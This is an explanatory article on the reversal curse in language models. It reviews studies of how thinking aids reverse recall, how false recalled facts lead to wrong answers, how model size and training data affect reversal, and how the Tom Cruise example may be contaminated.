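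In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked a model for the 10th king of Nepal. It gave the wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed all ten kings and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given the facts about the other nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of the same length instead. The researchers call this a classic example of priming, but it also resembles a search. The model may recite the kings in their familiar order and stop at the tenth, without a direct link from "10th king" to his name.

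The relative importance of the two mechanisms depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to priming, based on results over many attempts. On a single attempt, full thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly more than filler. (The figures for full thinking leave out a few questions, so the comparison is approximate.)

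### When the recalled facts are false

A model can recall false facts while thinking, and wrong answers often follow. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each trace (the text the model wrote while thinking) using a model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

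Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different traces for the same question. Traces with false facts still led to correct answers less often. This doesn't quite prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, because a bad start could lead to both. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise successful trace would be a more direct test.

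The researchers also estimated that keeping only the traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

A candidate search is especially vulnerable to false facts because it chooses the answer using whatever facts the model recalls. The model rejects Cruise if it recalls the wrong mother for him. If it wrongly recalls Pfeiffer as Brad Pitt's mother, it accepts Pitt, and its written reasoning supports that answer.

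### Search, priming or extra computation?

Gekhman and colleagues observed that traces tend to list candidate answers, recall relevant facts or describe a plan to search. A list of candidates looks like a search, but the model may not have used it to reach the answer. To find out, researchers would need to change the trace and see what happens to the answer. The three explanations predict different results for a reverse question:

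| Change to a successful trace | Candidate search | Priming | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with filler of the same length | Benefit disappears | Benefit disappears | Benefit remains |
| Replace the correct candidate with filler, but keep the other facts | Benefit disappears | Some benefit remains | Benefit remains |
| Keep the correct candidate, but give it a false B | Model rejects it | Some benefit remains | Benefit remains |

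Gekhman and colleagues ran a version of the second test, though not specifically on reverse questions. Their main filter removed only facts that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less, but still more than filler. Some of the benefit they attribute to priming therefore depends on the answer appearing in the list, which would also help a model that was choosing among candidates. The rest can't come from the model recognizing the answer in the list.

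The filler results are harder to interpret, because a benefit from filler doesn't rule out a hidden search. A model could be comparing candidates internally while it writes "Let me think." To test this, researchers could finetune models on invented composers, with 30 in one dataset and 3,000 in another, and ask who wrote a particular symphony. If the models are searching, accuracy should be much lower with 3,000 composers, even when the models know the forward facts equally well.

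Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile that thinking helped GPT-5 more with reverse questions than with forward ones. In models trained to think, thinking also made correct answers more consistent, so the researchers concluded that it doesn't help these models mainly by varying their answers and giving them more chances to be right. They also think the models are unlikely to have derived the answers from other facts, because each question concerns a single fact that needs no complex deduction.

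That argument is weaker for reverse questions, because a model that has only the link from a film to its festival needs several steps to get from the festival to the film. Greater consistency doesn't rule out a search either, since a model that reliably listed the right film would give the same answer each time.

The existing WikiProfile data could provide another test. A candidate search needs the forward fact, so it should rarely help with a reverse question if the model can't answer the corresponding forward question even with thinking. If thinking often helped with these reverse questions, the model would have to be finding the answers some other way.

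### Looking the answer up

A model with a search tool can avoid the problem. It can search the web for "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and find a page that calls her Tom Cruise's mother. A search engine can find such a page from either name. The page then becomes part of the prompt, so the model only has to reverse a fact it has just read.

When a model thinks without tools, it also puts the fact into its context before answering, but the fact has to come from its weights. It must think of Cruise before it can recall who his mother is. Gekhman and colleagues turned search off for their recall tests, but the models often planned searches in their thinking. In one case, Gemini-2.5-Flash did little more than restate the question and plan a search, then gave the correct year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It also got the year right with filler of similar length,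 but not with a single "Let me think."

A user can also supply the missing fact by accident. If an earlier answer in the same conversation names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother, the model can use that text to answer the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues advise people who test the curse to ask about the parent in a separate conversation and never to mention the child's name there.

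## Do larger models reverse better?

Larger models correctly answer more reverse questions about the world. But experiments that vary model size have found no sign that size helps a model reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training text. Both results can hold because developers usually train larger models on more text, and larger models memorize more of it, so they are more likely to have learned a fact in both orders.

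### GPT-3 at four sizes

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran Experiment 1 on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold range. They trained each size three times with different random seeds and averaged the log-probabilities of the correct and random names over ten new prompts per celebrity.

The table shows all three runs of the largest model and, for each smaller size, the run that came closest to a significant difference. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the model didn't distinguish between correct and random names.

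| Parameters | Correct name | Random name | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −11.12 | −10.15 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion | −10.31 | −9.32 | 0.11 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.20 | −9.26 | 0.07 |
| 175 billion | −10.47 | −10.28 | 0.81 |
| 175 billion | −19.49 | −18.79 | 0.66 |
| 175 billion | −10.87 | −11.15 | 0.62 |

A log-probability of −10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The run closest to significance, with 6.7 billion parameters, gave the random name a higher log-probability than the correct one. Only the last run gave the correct name a higher log-probability, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

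The test could have missed a weak link, because each run compared only 30 pairs of names. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals for the first and last 175-billion-parameter runs in which the correct name could be up to about four times as likely as a random one. Such an advantage might help a model that searches through candidates, but the correct name would still have a probability of only about 1 in 10,000, too low for the model to answer directly.

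The larger models may also have been trained with poorly chosen settings, because Berglund and colleagues picked the batch size and learning rate that worked best for the smallest model and used them for every size. One of the three 175-billion-parameter runs gave both names far lower probabilities than the other two did, so training at that size may have been less stable.

Their experiment on instructions avoids this problem. They tuned the settings separately for Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then trained each size five times, with 20 passes through the data each time. When the instructions put the answer before the question, accuracy stayed below 7% at every size and fluctuated during training without settling. The researchers attribute even those few correct answers to chance, which was more likely to produce them because many answers in the dataset were related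 to the questions.

Berglund and colleagues used finetuning rather than pretraining in both experiments because of the cost. For evidence on pretraining, they cite the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues, which found a similar asymmetry and covered models of up to 52 billion parameters.

### Newer models trained on one order

Lin and colleagues compared model sizes more recently. The table shows their word-overlap scores by model size on open questions that gave a name-first celebrity's description and asked for the name.

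| Model family | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 0.3% | 3.9% | not tested |
| Llama-3 | 2.7% | not tested | 3.3% |

The 13-billion-parameter models did slightly better on reversed questions than the 7-billion ones, but the 70-billion Llama-2 model got none right. These differences are too small to show a trend, especially because an answer with only the right first name earns partial credit. The researchers couldn't afford to tune the 70-billion models separately, so they reused the small models' settings. They blame this for the 70-billion Llama-2 model's slightly lower score on forward questions. The reused settings could also have hidden a small improvement in reversal, but probably not a large one.

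Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that the curse persists in newer models, but they don't compare sizes within one model family. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't published. Ma, Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone, and it almost never succeeded on reversals. Jeon and colleagues got a higher reverse score from Llama-3.1-8B than from Qwen-3.5-4B, but those models differ in training text and design as well as size.

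The evidence on size comes mainly from models released between 2020 and 2024, with at most 175 billion parameters. A much larger model could behave differently, but nothing in these results suggests an improvement that would continue with size.

### Why the score can rise anyway

Suppose the training text states a fact *r* times in the order that a reverse question needs, and a model needs *k* such statements to learn it. In this simplified picture, the model can answer the reverse question if

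r ≥ k

A larger model may need fewer repetitions, which lowers *k*, and more training text raises *r* for most facts, but neither change gives the model an inverse rule.

The numbers in the table are invented. The small model needs ten statements in a given order, and the large model needs three. The last column assumes that the large model is trained on ten times as much text, with the same mix of statements.

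| Statements in the usual order / other order | Small model | Large model | Large model with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 40 | Learns both | Learns both | Learns both |
| 36 / 4 | Usual order only | Learns both | Learns both |
| 20 / 1 | Usual order only | Usual order only | Learns both |
| 40 / 0 | Usual order only | Usual order only | Usual order only |

The small model can answer one of the four reverse questions, and the large model with more text can answer three. Neither can reverse the last fact, the only one that resembles the facts in Experiment 1.

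Zhu, Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made their small models deeper while keeping the training data at 50,000 sets of people. Accuracy rose on family questions that gave the second name and asked for the first, and was still rising beyond 30 layers. It also rose on questions about people's jobs. The researchers attribute both gains to a greater capacity for memorization, which is plausible for the family questions because the shuffled sentences often put the second name before the first.

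Gemma 3's results on WikiProfile show the effect for real facts. The one-billion-parameter model had stored so few facts that it had little to reverse, while the 27-billion-parameter model could recall more than a third of them in both directions without thinking.

A larger model can answer more reverse questions without narrowing the gap between forward and reverse recall. Many of the additional facts it learns are obscure, and the training text may state those in only one order. Suppose a small model can name the parents of 100 people and reverse 60 of those facts, while a large one can name the parents of 1,000 people and reverse 400. The large model answers more reverse questions, but it reverses only 40% of the facts it knows, compared with 60% for the small model.

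Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4's own answers to select the pairs for the celebrity-parent test. If a newer model selected its own pairs for a rerun, its list might be longer and more difficult. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to ask them all about the same pairs and report how many each could answer forwards.

### From 33% to 74%

Given a celebrity's parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity 33% of the time in 2023, while GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts in reverse on WikiProfile. The two tests have little in common, so these results don't show that the reversal curse has shrunk by more than half.

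| | GPT-4 and celebrities | GPT-5 and WikiProfile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1,573 pairs of child and parent | 2,150 Wikipedia facts on nine topics |
| Facts counted in the score | GPT-4 could name the parent | GPT-5 could reproduce the fact in or near its original context |
| Reverse question | Gives the parent and asks for a child | Gives the entity that came second in a Wikipedia passage |
| Standard for success | At least one of ten answers is correct | More than half of the gradable answers are correct, for both wordings |
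| Answers such as "I don't know" | Count as wrong | Left out of the score |

The different standards for success could by themselves produce almost any trend. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. It would have a 97% chance of success under the celebrity rule, but a 6% chance of passing one WikiProfile question with eight gradable answers and a 0.3% chance of passing both wordings of the question.

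GPT-5 therefore had to meet a stricter standard for each fact, but the choice of facts probably made its test easier. Calderon and colleagues describe their facts as relatively prominent, and they designed each question to have one answer, sometimes by adding details that narrow it down. The celebrity test, by contrast, often started from someone known only as a famous person's parent. These differences push the scores in opposite directions, and no simple correction would make them comparable.

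Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 but not the 2023 GPT-4 model. Even if they had tested both, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, and the two also differ in training text and in how OpenAI trained them to answer questions.

A useful rerun of the celebrity test would test several sizes of one recent model on the original pairs, with thinking on and off. Turning thinking off matters because a model that thinks could improve by listing celebrities and recalling their mothers, without storing any more facts in reverse. The newer studies by Lampinen, Lin, Calderon and their colleagues use other tests, so they don't provide this comparison.

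### Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a fair question

Many people test a new model by asking "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, from an online course, tells students that newer models will probably get this right and asks them to work out why, with a hint to consider when the reversal-curse study came out. The course gives no success rates, but its hint raises a real problem, because models trained after the study came out in September 2023 may have been trained on text about this question.

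Berglund and colleagues' paper contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as an example of the order they suspected was rare. Later papers repeat the case. For example, *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) includes the question about Cruise's mother with its answer, followed by the question about Pfeiffer's son.

Only some of this text would teach a model the reversed fact. Discussions of the curse usually mention Cruise first, and the experiments with repeated names in biographies suggest that such text helps little. A post that gives the question about Pfeiffer before the answer would help more. Nobody has reported how many texts of each kind a recent model was trained on, so contamination is a likely but unproven explanation for a correct answer.

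Contamination of this one pair would hardly affect the full test, because the pair contributes only 0.06 percentage points to the score. But it could mislead someone who judges a model by this famous example alone. A wrong answer to the example would still be informative, since the model would have failed despite extra chances to read the fact.

The invented celebrities are also public now. Berglund and colleagues' paper states in both orders that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", so a newer model may have read the fact both ways before any finetuning. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini for this before finetuning it. It performed near chance, which suggests that it hadn't learned the answers. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a newer model should make the same check or invent new people.

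### Can scale solve the problem?

Kitouni and colleagues say that reliable retrieval "cannot be solved with scale". *Energy-Based Transformers* likewise says that the curse appears in models "regardless of the size or scale", but only as background to a proposal for future research, so it adds no independent evidence about size.

Kitouni and colleagues' claim, taken literally, goes beyond what experiments on a few model sizes can establish. Their comparison of Mistral 7B with much smaller models also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. A better argument for their view is that training on "A is B" doesn't directly raise the probability of A given B, whatever the model's size. A larger model could still, in theory, learn a general rule from facts it has read in both orders, but the experiments on inverse rules suggest that name length, regularization and the number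 of example facts matter more than size. Wang and Sun found that depth didn't help with two-token names, and propose changing the model's design instead.

Golovneva and colleagues suggest that researchers may have been slow to notice the reversal curse because internet text probably states the most common facts in both directions. Berglund and colleagues similarly say that large, varied training sets may "mask" it.

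These claims don't really conflict. Kitouni and colleagues make an exception for cases where the model "has already seen the right sequence of tokens", and large training sets make those cases more common. But they have not eliminated the problem, since GPT-5 still had a nine-point gap between the two directions when it had to answer without reasoning first.

The clearest evidence that data matter more than size comes from changing the training data while keeping the model the same. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence, along with inferences that linked different documents, and added these to the finetuning data. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the invented celebrities then rose from near zero to about what it achieved with the facts in its prompt.

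If someone finetunes a model on a company's internal documents, and each document names a project and then its manager, a larger model will probably remember more of the managers. It still may not be able to say which project a given manager runs, because public text doesn't contain that fact in the other order. Adding sentences that start with the manager is more likely to help than using a larger model.
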